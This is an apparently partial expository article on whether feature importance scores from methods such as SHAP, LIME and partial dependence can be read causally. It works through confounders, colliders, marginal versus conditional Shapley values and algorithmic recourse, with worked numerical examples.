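# Can feature importance be read causally? Confounders, colliders and watermarks in model explanations

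## Importance scores and causal questions

Feature importance measures how much each input to a machine learning model matters to the model's predictions. The methods that compute it belong to explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), a field that aims to make trained models understandable to people. Doctors, banks, scientists and regulators use the results to check that a model works properly, to learn about the world behind the data, or to find something worth changing in that world. People often read a high score causally, as a sign that the feature drives the thing the model predicts. This reading is sometimes right, but that depends on how the data came about, and the usual methods take little or no account of that.

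*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) uses critical care as its example. A neural network receives facts about a patient, called features, such as age and pre-existing conditions. The target is what the developers want to predict, here whether the patient dies. They fit the model to the records of past patients by adjusting its internal parameters until its predictions match the recorded deaths and survivals as closely as possible. For a new patient, the model then returns an output, such as a 40% risk of death. The outcome is what actually happens to the patient. If a clerk enters the patient's age as 84 instead of 48, the output changes, but the patient's actual risk of death stays the same unless a doctor acts on the output.

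An importance score can be global, with one number for age across the whole model, or local, with a separate number for each patient. Local scores also go by the name of attributions. (In mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, "feature" usually means a piece of information in the network's internal activations, as *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes. An input feature is something plainer: a column in a table, or a pixel.)

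### How the main scores work

The simplest case is a linear model, $f(x) = b + \sum_j w_j x_j$, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. The weight $w_j$ is the change in output for one more unit of feature $j$, so people often use it as the feature's importance score. A neural network has no single weight per feature, but it has a gradient, the rate at which the output changes as one feature moves slightly from its present value. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues point out in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) that for a linear model the gradient is the weight.

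Permutation importance measures how much a model's error grows when one column of the data is shuffled, so that each patient gets some other patient's age, for example. Leo Breiman proposed this in 2001 for random forests, which are large collections of decision trees. In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) define it as the error after shuffling divided by the error before. A ratio of 1 means shuffling made no difference, and a ratio of 2 means the error doubled. They also stress that the ratio describes one particular model. Because two models can predict equally well from different features, they propose reporting the highest and lowest ratios among all the well-performing models of a chosen type.

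Friedman (2001) introduced the partial dependence plot in *Greedy Function Approximation*. To draw one, an analyst sets a feature to the same value for everyone in the data, leaves the other features as they are, and averages the model's outputs. If the feature is age, repeating this for 50, 51 and so on gives a curve of average output against age.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the winnings of a team among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the widely used SHAP method on them. The features are the players, and the output for one patient is the prize. The score of feature $j$ is

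$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where $F$ is the set of all features, $S$ runs over every subset without $j$, and $v(S)$ is the expected output for someone who knows only the features in $S$. The bracket is the change in expected output on learning feature $j$. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $j$, so the formula averages the change over orderings.

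Suppose an invented model has two features, "over 70" and "heart failure", so there are only two orderings. It predicts a 4% risk of death for patients with neither, 12% for those who are only over 70, 8% for those with only heart failure, and 40% for those with both. If the four groups are equally large, the average prediction is 16%. If we know only that a patient is over 70, the expected prediction rises to 26%, the average of 12% and 40%. If we know only that the patient has heart failure, it rises to 24%. For a patient with both, age adds 10 points if it comes first (16 to 26) and 16 points if it comes second (24 to 40), which averages to a score of 13. Heart failure adds 8 or 14 points, which averages to 11. The scores sum to 24, the difference between this patient's 40% and the average of 16%.

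Age and heart failure are independent in this population. When features are correlated, researchers disagree about whether to draw the left-out features independently of the known ones (marginal Shapley values) or conditional on them (conditional Shapley values). For a linear model, the marginal Shapley value of feature $j$ is $w_j(x_j - \bar{x}_j)$, the weight times the patient's distance from the average. With a weight of 0.5 points per year and an average age of 60, an 80-year-old gets 10 points for age.

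Some versions of the score don't use the model. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) defines the bracketed term using the expected value of the target itself, given the features in $S$ with and without $j$. If a model predicts as well as the features allow, these scores equal the conditional Shapley values of its output.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a method for explaining a single prediction. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, such as a text with some words missing or an image with some patches greyed out, and runs the original model on each. It then fits a linear model with only a few features to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the real input. The linear model's coefficients are the importance scores. In the paper's illustration, a model predicts that a patient has flu. Sneezing and headache get positive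 scores, and the absence of fatigue gets a negative one.

Plain gradients have a blind spot that integrated gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, removes. Their example is a function that climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although the output has risen by 1 since $x = 0$. The remedy is to choose a baseline input $x'$, such as a black image, and to average the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input:

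$$\mathrm{IG}_j(x) = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_j}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average slope is one half. Multiplying it by the distance, 2, gives a score of 1. In general, the scores add up to the difference between the model's output at the input and its output at the baseline.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards through a neural network (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015, *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*). It starts with the output and divides it among the neurons of the layer below in proportion to what each contributed. If a neuron has a relevance of 8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they receive 6 and 2. This repeats down to the pixels, and the total stays the same at every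 layer. Bach and colleagues warn that conserving the total does not guarantee a unique or meaningful answer.

These methods can disagree even about a simple function. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$, the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of zero for both and an input of $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$. Integrated gradients give all the credit to $x_1$, the smaller number. A Shapley calculation that switches each feature from its baseline to its actual value splits the credit equally, because the output stays at zero until both have changed. The function is fully known, so the difference must come from how each method defines credit.

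The methods also differ in how much information they need besides the model. Gradients and LRP need only the input, and integrated gradients also need a baseline. Partial dependence and Shapley values use the distribution of feature values in the data. Permutation importance also uses the recorded targets, because it measures error. Settling a causal question would require knowing which variables in the data affect which others, and none of these standard calculations takes that information as an input.

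### Causal graphs and the do-operator

A causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects, provides that information. Following the arrows never leads back to the starting variable. Two variables can be statistically associated when a path connects them, whichever way its arrows point. Whether the path transmits an association depends on which of three ways the arrows meet at each variable in between.

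In a chain, A → B → C, A affects C through the middle variable B, which is called a mediator. For example, a blood thinner reduces clotting, and less clotting means fewer strokes, so taking the drug is associated with having fewer strokes. Comparing only patients whose blood clots equally readily holds clotting fixed. If the drug affects strokes only through clotting, knowing who took it then no longer helps predict who will have a stroke.

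In a common-cause structure, A ← B → C, A and C are also correlated, but because B causes both. Age turns hair grey and raises the risk of heart disease, so grey hair predicts heart disease, though not among people of the same age. When A is a feature and C is the target, B is a confounder.

The collider, A → B ← C, reverses both rules. Martin and Haufe describe a blood glucose test for diabetes in which the patient has ignored the instruction to skip breakfast. Diabetes and breakfast both raise the reading, but in their example the two are unrelated, and the path between them transmits no association. Among patients with the same high reading, however, those who ate little are more likely to have diabetes, because something must have raised their glucose. Holding a collider fixed thus creates an association between its causes. Holding a consequence of the collider fixed can do the same,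 as when a clinic studies only the patients it called back because of a high reading.

A longer path carries association only if no variable along it blocks it. If every path between two variables is blocked, they are independent. Independent variables usually have no open path between them, but two open paths can carry opposite associations that cancel.

Causal inference uses different notation for observing a variable and setting it. $P(Y \mid X = x)$ is the distribution of $Y$ among cases where $X$ happens to have the value $x$. $P(Y \mid do(X = x))$ is the distribution that would follow if somebody set $X$ to $x$, as in an experiment. *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019) explains that the do-operator removes every arrow into $X$ from the graph and leaves the rest unchanged.

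Suppose half the patients in an intensive care unit are severely ill. Doctors give a certain drug to 80% of the severely ill and 20% of the others. The drug has no effect on survival, and 40% of the severely ill die, compared with 10% of the others. Four in five of the patients who got the drug are severely ill, so 34% of them die. Only one in five of the patients who didn't get it are severely ill, so 16% of them die. The observed difference is 18 percentage points, yet 25% of all patients would die whether doctors gave the drug to everybody or to nobody. The difference arises because severity affects both who gets the drug and who dies. Treating all patients the same way removes the effect of severity on who gets the drug, and with it the whole association.

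Observational data can sometimes give the same answer as an experiment. A back-door path from $X$ to the outcome starts with an arrow pointing into $X$, like the path from the drug back to severity and on to death. If a set of variables $Z$ blocks all such paths and contains no consequence of $X$, then within each level of $Z$, observing $X$ gives the same outcome probabilities as setting it. Among severely ill patients, 40% die with the drug and 40% die without it. But the analyst has to know that severity belongs in $Z$, and the hospital has to have recorded it.

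### Three claims in one score

If the developers train a model on this unit's data with the drug as its only feature, its best possible predictions are 34% for patients on the drug and 16% for the rest. Half the patients get the drug, so the average prediction is 25%, and the Shapley score for a patient on the drug is +9 points. Someone who hears that the drug is "important" may interpret this as any of three claims.

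| Claim about feature A | What has to be true | The drug |
|---|---|---|
| Changing A changes the output | $f$ differs between two inputs that differ only in A | Yes: 16% becomes 34% |
| A is associated with the outcome | A and $Y$ are not independent | Yes: 34% of treated patients die, 16% of the others |
| Changing A changes the outcome | $P(Y \mid do(A = a))$ differs between two values of A | No: 25% die either way |

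Researchers have turned each claim into a formal requirement. Sundararajan and colleagues include an axiom that any feature on which the function does not mathematically depend must get a score of zero. Wilming and colleagues call a feature important only if it is associated with the target, a condition later named the statistical association property (SAP). *Null importance* (2026) measures causal relevance by the largest gap between $P(Y \mid do(X = x))$ and $P(Y \mid do(X = x'))$ over all pairs of values, and treats a feature as causally null when that gap is zero.

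No claim in the table guarantees the others. The drug is associated with death but has no effect on it. A suppressor, a feature that helps the model only by removing noise from another feature, can change the output without being associated with the outcome. It is also common for a model not to use a genuine cause because another feature already carries the same information, in which case changing the cause changes the outcome but not the model's output.

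Checking a model can take more than the claim about the output. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it got 94% of held-out posts right. LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting", which came from the message headers. The word appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. To judge the classifier untrustworthy, readers also had to know that the word has nothing to do with religion and would not predict the group elsewhere.

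Haufe and colleagues argue from steps of this kind. A radiologist who distrusts a cancer model because its scores highlight harmless tissue assumes that a high score means an association with cancer. Haufe and colleagues conclude that diagnosing models and data also requires high scores to mean such an association. Their argument is convincing for many checks but does not cover every use they mention. A developer who wants to drop unused inputs needs to know only which features the model depends on, and dropping a suppressor would make the predictions worse. A loan applicant who wants a different decision from the bank's model is also asking about the model's output.

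A feature only needs to be associated with the outcome to suggest a hypothesis, because an experiment can then test whether it is a cause. For example, a disease might depend on a combination of genes that no one has thought to test. A model might pick up the combination, and researchers might then find it through the importance scores. *Feature salience* (2026) lists what a feature found this way might turn out to be: a cause of the target, like a mutation that raises the risk of a disease; an effect of the target; or a confounded feature, which shares a hidden cause with the target. Developers do not normally build models to tell these apart, so people who know the field have to decide which it is.

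Choosing an intervention requires a causal claim about the outcome itself. A bank that advises an applicant to raise their salary may want to make repayment more likely, and a hospital that searches a mortality model for promising medications wants to save lives. If the model's best predictor is a symptom, treating the symptom will lower the predicted risk but may do nothing for the disease. *FADO* (2026) ranks features by the estimated effect of intervening on each one, and its rankings differ qualitatively from those based on the usual predictive scores.

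SHAP's documentation includes a warning against reading importance scores causally, *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, including SHAP's co-creator Scott Lundberg. They simulated 10,000 customers of a subscription service, so they knew the true effect of every feature on renewal. SHAP ranked the customer's discount, advertising spend and the number of bugs the customer reported as the model's top three features. Neither advertising nor reporting a bug had any effect on renewal. Discounts had a small positive effect, but the model had learned a negative relationship. This didn't matter for forecasting revenue, because customers who report bugs do renew more often. But a manager using the scores to decide how to keep customers would have been misled about all three features. The scores did track the true effect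 of one feature, the state of the regional economy, which in the simulation had no strong link to the other features and shared no hidden cause with renewal.

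## Effects on the model's output

Importance scores can be read as the causal effects of inputs on the model's output, without any knowledge of the process that produced the data. A trained model computes its output from its inputs, so the inputs cause the output regardless of how those inputs arose. Anyone with access to the model can test such an effect by changing an input and running the model again.

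Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, used this fact to argue for marginal Shapley values over conditional ones. The two versions differ in how $v(S)$ fills in the features outside the known set $S$. With $x_S$ for the known values and $X_{\bar S}$ for the remaining features, the two definitions are

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = E[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = E[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \mid X_S = x_S]$$

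If we know only that a patient is 80, the marginal version fills in the other features from patients of all ages, while the conditional version uses only 80-year-olds.

### Setting an input

Janzing and colleagues separate two things that normally coincide: a patient's true age and the number in the model's age field. The true features may affect each other or share hidden causes in any way. The fields don't affect each other, because typing 80 into the age field does nothing to the entry for blood pressure. Setting the age field therefore cuts its link to the true age, and with it every association between that field and the others. The other fields keep the joint distribution they have in the whole population:

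$$E[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$$

The right-hand side is the marginal $v(S)$, which preserves the correlations among the left-out features and drops only their correlations with the features in $S$. The only causal knowledge the derivation uses is that the inputs cause the output.

Each difference $v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)$ in the Shapley formula is then an average effect on the output, namely the change that follows when somebody also sets input $j$ to its actual value. The Shapley value averages these effects over all orderings, so in general it is not the effect of any one change. (A partial dependence plot shows the marginal $v(S)$ for a single feature.)

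Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional expectation. Because that is hard to compute, they assumed that features are independent and used the marginal expectation as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues conclude that the marginal expectation is the right quantity to use, and they wanted to stop other researchers from trying to improve SHAP with better estimates of the conditional one.

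### A copied feature

Their main example is the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, which ignores $x_2$, in a population where $x_2$ always equals $x_1$. Suppose that both features have a mean of zero and that the case to explain has $x_1 = x_2 = 4$. The output is 4 and the average output is 0, so there are 4 points to divide between the two features.

| Known features | Expected output, marginal | Expected output, conditional |
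|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 4 | 4 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 4 |
| Both | 4 | 4 |

The versions disagree only when $x_2$ alone is known. The marginal version then draws $x_1$ from the whole population, where it averages zero, while in the conditional version $x_1$ must also be 4. So in the marginal version $x_1$ adds 4 points whether it comes first or second and $x_2$ adds nothing, which gives scores of 4 and 0. In the conditional version, whichever feature comes first adds 4 points and the other adds nothing, so each feature's average over the two orders is 2 points.

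The 2 points for the unused input $x_2$ are consistent with the Shapley rule that a player who contributes nothing gets nothing. Janzing and colleagues explain that the rule applies to $v$, not to $f$. In the conditional game $x_2$ does contribute, because learning its value changes the expected output. So a non-zero conditional score does not establish that the model uses a feature, though a non-zero marginal score does. A marginal score of zero doesn't prove that the model ignores a feature, because in a linear model any feature whose value equals its average gets a zero.

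The features need not be exact copies for this to happen. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, works out the conditional scores for a linear model with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and two features that have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$. The score of the second feature is

$$\phi_2 = w_2 x_2 + \frac{\rho\, w_1}{2}\,x_2 - \frac{\rho\, w_2}{2}\,x_1$$

The first term is the marginal score. If the model ignores $x_2$, then $w_2 = 0$ and only $\rho\, w_1 x_2 / 2$ remains. For example, with a correlation of $\rho = 0.5$, $w_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 4$, the unused feature gets a score of 1.

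Janzing and colleagues also ran simulations with linear models, using artificial data with 3 and 10 features and smartphone sensor data from which they repeatedly picked four features at random and predicted one from the other three. They defined the correct score as the feature's weight times the difference between its value and its average, which for a linear model is the marginal Shapley value. Marginal scores came out closer to this than conditional ones, but given that definition, the simulations only measure how much the two versions differ. The case for preferring one has to rest on the causal argument.

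### Indirect influence

The causal argument is sound for anyone who wants to know what the model does with its inputs, but some people want to know how the output varies with a feature, whether or not the model uses it. Suppose a bank removes ethnicity from its loan model but keeps the applicant's postcode, and the two are strongly correlated. The marginal score for ethnicity must be zero, because ethnicity is not an input. The conditional score can be large, because knowing an applicant's ethnicity changes what output to expect. An auditor would want to see the conditional score when looking for redlining, in which lenders disadvantage an ethnic group through its neighbourhoods.

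Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues call this the indirect influence debate in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020). They cite Adler and colleagues, who count what other features reveal about a feature as part of that feature's information, and Merrick and Taly, who find it paradoxical to credit an input that has no effect on the output.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, show the effect in real data. They trained a linear model on 25,535 participants in a US health survey to predict death within five years, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. The model did not use body mass index, but when they included it in the conditional calculation, it still received credit and the scores of the other features shrank. They suggest that an auditor could detect a model's hidden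 reliance on an excluded sensitive trait this way, though they add that a plain correlation analysis can find such proxies too. A non-zero score is only a first hint, because any trait correlated with something the model uses would receive one, even if that something is a legitimate reason for the decision.

"True to the Model or True to the Data?" argues that the right version of the Shapley value depends on whether the user wants scores that are true to the model or true to the data. The researchers support this with two experiments. In the first, they predicted defaults on loans from the lending site LendingClub. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them, one after another, with the population average. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when they followed the marginal ranking. This result was nearly guaranteed, because in their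 model the marginal score equals the change in log odds that the replacement produces.

In their second, more informative experiment, Chen and colleagues used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them, chosen at random, plus noise. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that sets many of its weights to zero and tends to keep only a few genes from each correlated group. Ranking genes by conditional scores recovered more of the 40 true causes than ranking by marginal scores. When the lasso keeps a stand-in for a true cause, the cause itself has a marginal score of zero but a nonzero conditional score. Marginal scores also improved when they replaced the lasso with an elastic net, which spreads its weights over correlated genes. A biologist who wants a shortlist for laboratory tests can therefore use either an elastic net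 or conditional scores to spread importance over correlated genes. Neither method shows which gene in a correlated group is the cause.

*What Does Explainable AI Explain?* (Freiesleben, 2022) classifies explanations by whether they are causal or associative, and by whether they concern the model or the phenomenon it models. On that scheme, marginal Shapley values are causal and concern the model. Conditional Shapley values are associative and describe the phenomenon only to the extent that the model has captured it.

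### Impossible inputs and extra models

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two versions a "catch-22" because each has a serious defect. The marginal version runs the model on inputs that could not occur. They describe a dataset in which the third feature is the product of the first two. Holding the first two fixed and drawing the third from the population almost always breaks this rule. Rozenfeld's example is a person under 16 with a driver's licence. Such cases never appear in the training data, so the model's outputs for them are arbitrary, but those outputs still affect the scores of ordinary people.

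In the copied-feature example, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, so the models $x_1$ and $10x_1 - 9x_2$ always give the same output, and no amount of real data could distinguish them. Yet when $x_1 = x_2 = 4$, the marginal scores are 4 and 0 for the first model and 40 and −36 for the second. The conditional scores are 2 and 2 for both. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Aas, Jullum and Løland similarly objected, on behalf of risk managers, that marginal scores can be implausibly large for highly correlated features.

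Someone who wants to hide a model's discrimination can exploit the same weakness. Slack and colleagues, cited by Kumar and colleagues, built models that discriminate on a protected trait when they receive realistic inputs but behave differently on the artificial combinations that SHAP generates, so the resulting scores make the models look fair.

Conditional scores avoid impossible inputs, but calculating them requires knowing how the features are related. An exact calculation with $d$ features requires $2^d$ distributions, which is about a million for 20 features. In practice, analysts have to estimate these distributions with another model, and errors in that model affect the scores.

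Kumar and colleagues also prove that adding a redundant column changes conditional scores, even if the model's outputs stay the same. In the invented mortality model, being over 70 scored 13 points and heart failure 11. Age added 10 points if it came first and 16 if it came after heart failure. If the hospital's data also contain a column for a drug that exactly the patients with heart failure take, age comes first in only a third of the orderings and adds 16 points in the rest, so its score rises to 14. Heart failure and the drug get 5 points each. An auditor who includes the drug column would therefore report a different score for age than one who leaves it out, for the same model and patients. If the model doesn't use the drug column, the marginal scores stay at 13 and 11.

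### Later positions

Rozenfeld sides with Janzing and colleagues and adds an argument against conditional scores. With two features, these scores equal the average of two causal calculations, one that assumes the first feature affects the second and one that assumes the reverse. In the example of the copy, the first assumption gives all 4 points to $x_1$ and the second gives all 4 to $x_2$, so each feature's average is 2. Rozenfeld concludes that the conditional approach treats correlation as causation and that analysts should avoid it. By contrast, Rozenfeld considers impossible inputs a practical problem that analysts can often remedy at least in part.

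The first conclusion follows only if the scores are meant to be causal. An auditor can ask how much an applicant's ethnicity reveals about the bank's decision without claiming that ethnicity affects postcode or that postcode affects ethnicity. Impossible inputs also seem to be more than a practical problem, because more data can help when a combination of features is rare but not when it cannot occur. An impossible combination has no correct output for the model to learn, so the marginal scores depend on the output that the training method happened to produce for it.

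Researchers still have not settled on one version. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) presents the case for each and mainly uses the conditional one. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard and leaves the marginal one aside. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of widely used tools such as TreeSHAP, which is SHAP for tree-based models, default to the marginal version. It describes this version as having a principled causal interpretation about the prediction function, and reports that existing software for conditional scores, including *shapr* (2025), gives no confidence intervals with proven coverage for global importance. Because defaults vary, a published "SHAP value" for correlated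 features is hard to interpret unless the publication states which version was computed.

### Advice to a rejected applicant

People rejected by a model often want to know what they could change to get a different decision. Advice on this is called algorithmic recourse. In the United States, lenders must give the principal reasons when they deny someone credit. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, write that lenders typically do this by listing the features with the highest SHAP or LIME scores.

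Even a causal score for the output often doesn't help people who want a different decision, because a Shapley value compares the applicant with the average and gives little information about the effect of a further change. Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has one feature, $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$, where $x$ has mean 0 and variance 1. The average output is 0. Someone with $x = 1$ gets the maximum output, 2, so any change in $x$ would lower it. But their Shapley value is +2, and they might wrongly conclude from it that raising $x$ further would raise the output.

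Cheon and colleagues measured how often changing a feature listed in an explanation would reverse the model's decision. One of their datasets covers 5,842 consumers from the credit-scoring company FICO. They trained a logistic regression to predict repayment, and for everyone it rejected they listed the four features with the highest SHAP or LIME scores. They then tried every feasible change to each feature, which excluded changes such as becoming younger. In 77.3% of the SHAP lists and 92.7% of the LIME lists, no feature could reverse the decision by itself. This was partly because many rejected applicants had no single feature that could. No feasible change would have reversed the decision for 22.2% of them, and another 36.8% would have had to change several features at once. The remaining 41.0% could have reversed it by changing just one feature, but the lists often left that feature out.

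Their alternative scores each feature by the share of feasible changes to it that would lead to approval. In their example, a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor would be approved with two loans or none, but not with one. The number of loans therefore scores two thirds, finding a guarantor scores 1, and age is excluded because nobody can choose to change it. This is a more useful measure of effects on the output, though it can still lead to odd advice. In another dataset, one applicant earning 4,100 a month could get the loan by changing their income only if it fell by at least 581.

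Even someone who knows exactly what changes a model's output may not know what changes the real outcome. Suppose that 90% of borrowers with three or more credit cards repay their loans and 70% of the others do, only because people with steady jobs tend to have more cards. A model that uses only the number of cards predicts 90% and 70%, and the bank lends to anyone above 80%. If a rejected applicant with one card opens two more, the output rises from 70% to 90% and the bank approves the loan, but the applicant's job and chance of repaying have not changed. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the similar example of opening dummy card accounts to raise a credit score.

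König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, distinguish acceptance, a change in the model's decision, from improvement, a change in the outcome the model predicts. In one of their simulations, a model assesses programmers using causes of skill, such as a degree, and effects of skill, such as how often they upload code to GitHub. They tested two established recourse methods that look for the change that alters the decision with the least effort. One of these methods accounts for how the features affect each other, but both recommended only polishing the GitHub profile. Applicants who followed this advice were accepted, but almost none became qualified. König and colleagues propose a method that looks for the change that improves the outcome with the least effort. It recommended getting a degree or more experience, which takes more effort than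 polishing a profile.

Acceptance without improvement may not last, either. If many applicants inflate their GitHub activity, it stops predicting skill, and a company that retrains its model on the new data will give it less weight. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) simulated this for a model that predicts first-year college grades in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*. After retraining, the acceptance rate fell by nearly 80% among people who had followed the advice of the two established methods, but did not change for the improvement-focused method. The simulation deliberately made effects of the target easier to change than causes, so a drop this large is possible but not necessarily typical.

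Advice to change a cause can also fail. In another of their examples, 55% of the applicants with a degree are qualified, so the model accepts them all. The people it rejects have no degree and lack an unrecorded quality that helps make people qualified. If they all get degrees, only 18% of them become qualified. Once they make up a fifth of the data, a retrained model rejects everyone with a degree, including those who had one from the start.

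To recommend improvements, the 2022 method needs at least a causal graph that includes the target, and it assumes that no unrecorded variable affects more than one variable in the graph. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup acknowledge that such graphs are rarely available and that the assumption is hard to test.

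## Effects on the outcome: confounders and mediators

Under some conditions, an importance score measures how the real outcome would change if somebody changed the feature. The clearest case is the partial dependence plot, which has the same formula as one Judea Pearl published in 1993 for calculating causal effects from observational data. In *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, Zhao and Hastie (2019) start from this coincidence and work out when an analyst can use it.

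### When partial dependence is a causal effect

Let $X$ be the feature of interest and $Z$ all the other inputs together. The partial dependence of a model $f$ at the value $x$ is then

$$\mathrm{PD}(x) = E_Z\bigl[f(x, Z)\bigr]$$

Pearl's formula, the back-door adjustment, is

$$E[Y \mid do(X = x)] = E_Z\bigl[E[Y \mid X = x, Z]\bigr]$$

The inner expectation on the right is the average outcome among cases with $X = x$ and a particular value of $Z$, which is also what a good predictive model estimates. If $f$ matches this average, the two formulas give the same number.

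In the intensive care unit described earlier, doctors gave a useless drug mostly to severely ill patients. A model that uses both the drug and the severity predicts a 40% risk of death for the severely ill and 10% for the others, whether or not they get the drug. Half the patients are severely ill, so the partial dependence is 25% with or without the drug, which correctly shows no effect. The model that used only the drug predicted 34% with it and 16% without it.

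Partial dependence equals the causal effect under four conditions:

1. The other inputs block every back-door path between the feature and the outcome. In practice, the data must include the confounders, or other variables that cut off their influence.
2. The feature does not affect any of the other inputs.
3. The model fits well, so that its output is close to the true average outcome for each combination of values.
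4. The data contain enough cases of each combination. If doctors gave the drug to every severely ill patient, no data could show how such patients do without it, and the model would have to extrapolate.

Only the third condition is about the model, and the usual tests of predictive accuracy only partly check it. The conditions on blocked paths and unaffected inputs make up Pearl's back-door criterion, and an analyst needs outside knowledge of the subject to judge whether they hold.

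Zhao and Hastie applied the idea to a well-known dataset of 506 areas around Boston, to see how air pollution affects house prices. They assumed that pollution does not affect any of the other recorded variables, such as crime and the number of rooms per house, and that those variables block all the back-door paths. They trained three kinds of model, and the resulting curves suggest that prices hardly respond to nitrogen oxides until the concentration reaches about 0.67 parts per 10 million, and then drop. Zhao and Hastie leave open whether pollution causes the drop or whether the most polluted areas have some other, unrecorded drawback. They recommend using such plots to find causal hypotheses, which a designed study should then test.

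Adjusting for confounders can greatly change an estimated effect. Zhao and Hastie also looked at 39,797 articles from the news site Mashable, where articles with strongly positive or negative titles get more shares. The raw difference is up to 30%, but the title's effect estimated from the partial dependence plot is no more than 10%. They treated all other recorded variables as possible confounders, because editors usually settle the title late.

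Marginal Shapley values use this kind of average for every set of features, so the back-door criterion can guarantee a causal reading of all the scores together only if no feature affects another. Such independence is rare in real data, but a single feature can meet the conditions by itself, as the regional economy did in the SHAP documentation's simulated subscription service.

### Confounders that create or hide importance

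The simplest failure needs only three variables. A hidden variable $U$ affects both a feature $W$ and the outcome $Y$:

$$W = U + e_1, \qquad Y = U + e_2$$

Here $U$, $e_1$ and $e_2$ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Setting $W$ does nothing to $Y$. But a linear model that predicts $Y$ from $W$ gives it a weight of

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(W, Y)}{\mathrm{Var}(W)} = \frac{1}{2} = 0.5$$

Half of the variance of $W$ comes from $U$, so the best linear guess for somebody with $W = 2$ is that their $U$ and $Y$ are both 1. The model correctly predicts $Y = 1$, and $W$ gets a Shapley score of 1 point, but setting $W$ to 2 for everybody would leave the average of $Y$ at zero.

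A confounder can also hide a real effect. Suppose that $W$ is the dose of a medicine, $U$ is how ill the patient was at the start, and $Y$ is how bad the symptoms are a week later. Sicker patients get higher doses, and each unit of the medicine reduces the symptoms by half a point:

$$W = U + e_1, \qquad Y = -0.5\,W + U + e_2$$

The covariance of $W$ and $Y$ is now $-0.5 \times 2 + 1 = 0$. A linear model gives the dose no weight, because the benefit of a higher dose exactly offsets the worse starting point of the patients who get it. If the variables are normally distributed, $W$ and $Y$ are independent, and a more flexible model would find no relationship either.

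Such an exact balance would be a coincidence, but the weight can have the wrong sign without it. In this example the weight is the true effect plus 0.5, so a medicine with a true effect of −0.2 gets a weight of +0.3 and looks harmful. Data on $W$ and $Y$ alone are not enough to distinguish that medicine from a harmful one.

If the hospital records $U$ and the model uses it, the weight of $W$ becomes correct in all these cases. A rough measurement of $U$ removes only part of the error. In the example where $W$ has no effect, suppose the data include a severity score $S = U + e_3$, with as much noise as signal. The best linear prediction of $Y$ is then $(W + S)/3$, so the weight of $W$ falls from one half to one third, although the correct weight is zero.

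A model can leave out a confounder and lose little predictive accuracy, so accuracy is a poor way to detect the omission. *Failure of Machine Learning to infer causal effects*, a page in the documentation of the Python library scikit-learn, demonstrates this on 10,000 simulated people. A college degree raises their hourly wage by 2 units, and ability raises both the wage and the chance of getting a degree. A linear model with all the relevant features recovers the true weights and explains 97.5% of the variance in wages. A linear model that omits ability still explains 96.8%, but it overstates the effect of a degree. Based on the simulation's settings, its weight for a degree would be about 3 instead of 2.

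The association can also come from the outcome affecting the feature. In an example from Zhao and Hastie, each hour of study raises a student's grade, and a teacher can use grades to estimate how long students studied. The grade is then an important feature in a useful model, but giving a student a few extra points will not change how long they studied. Adding more inputs doesn't help, because the target directly affects the feature.

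### Mediators

A feature can also get too little credit because the model knows too much. Suppose that $X$ affects $Y$ only through a mediator $M$:

$$M = X + e_1, \qquad Y = M + e_2$$

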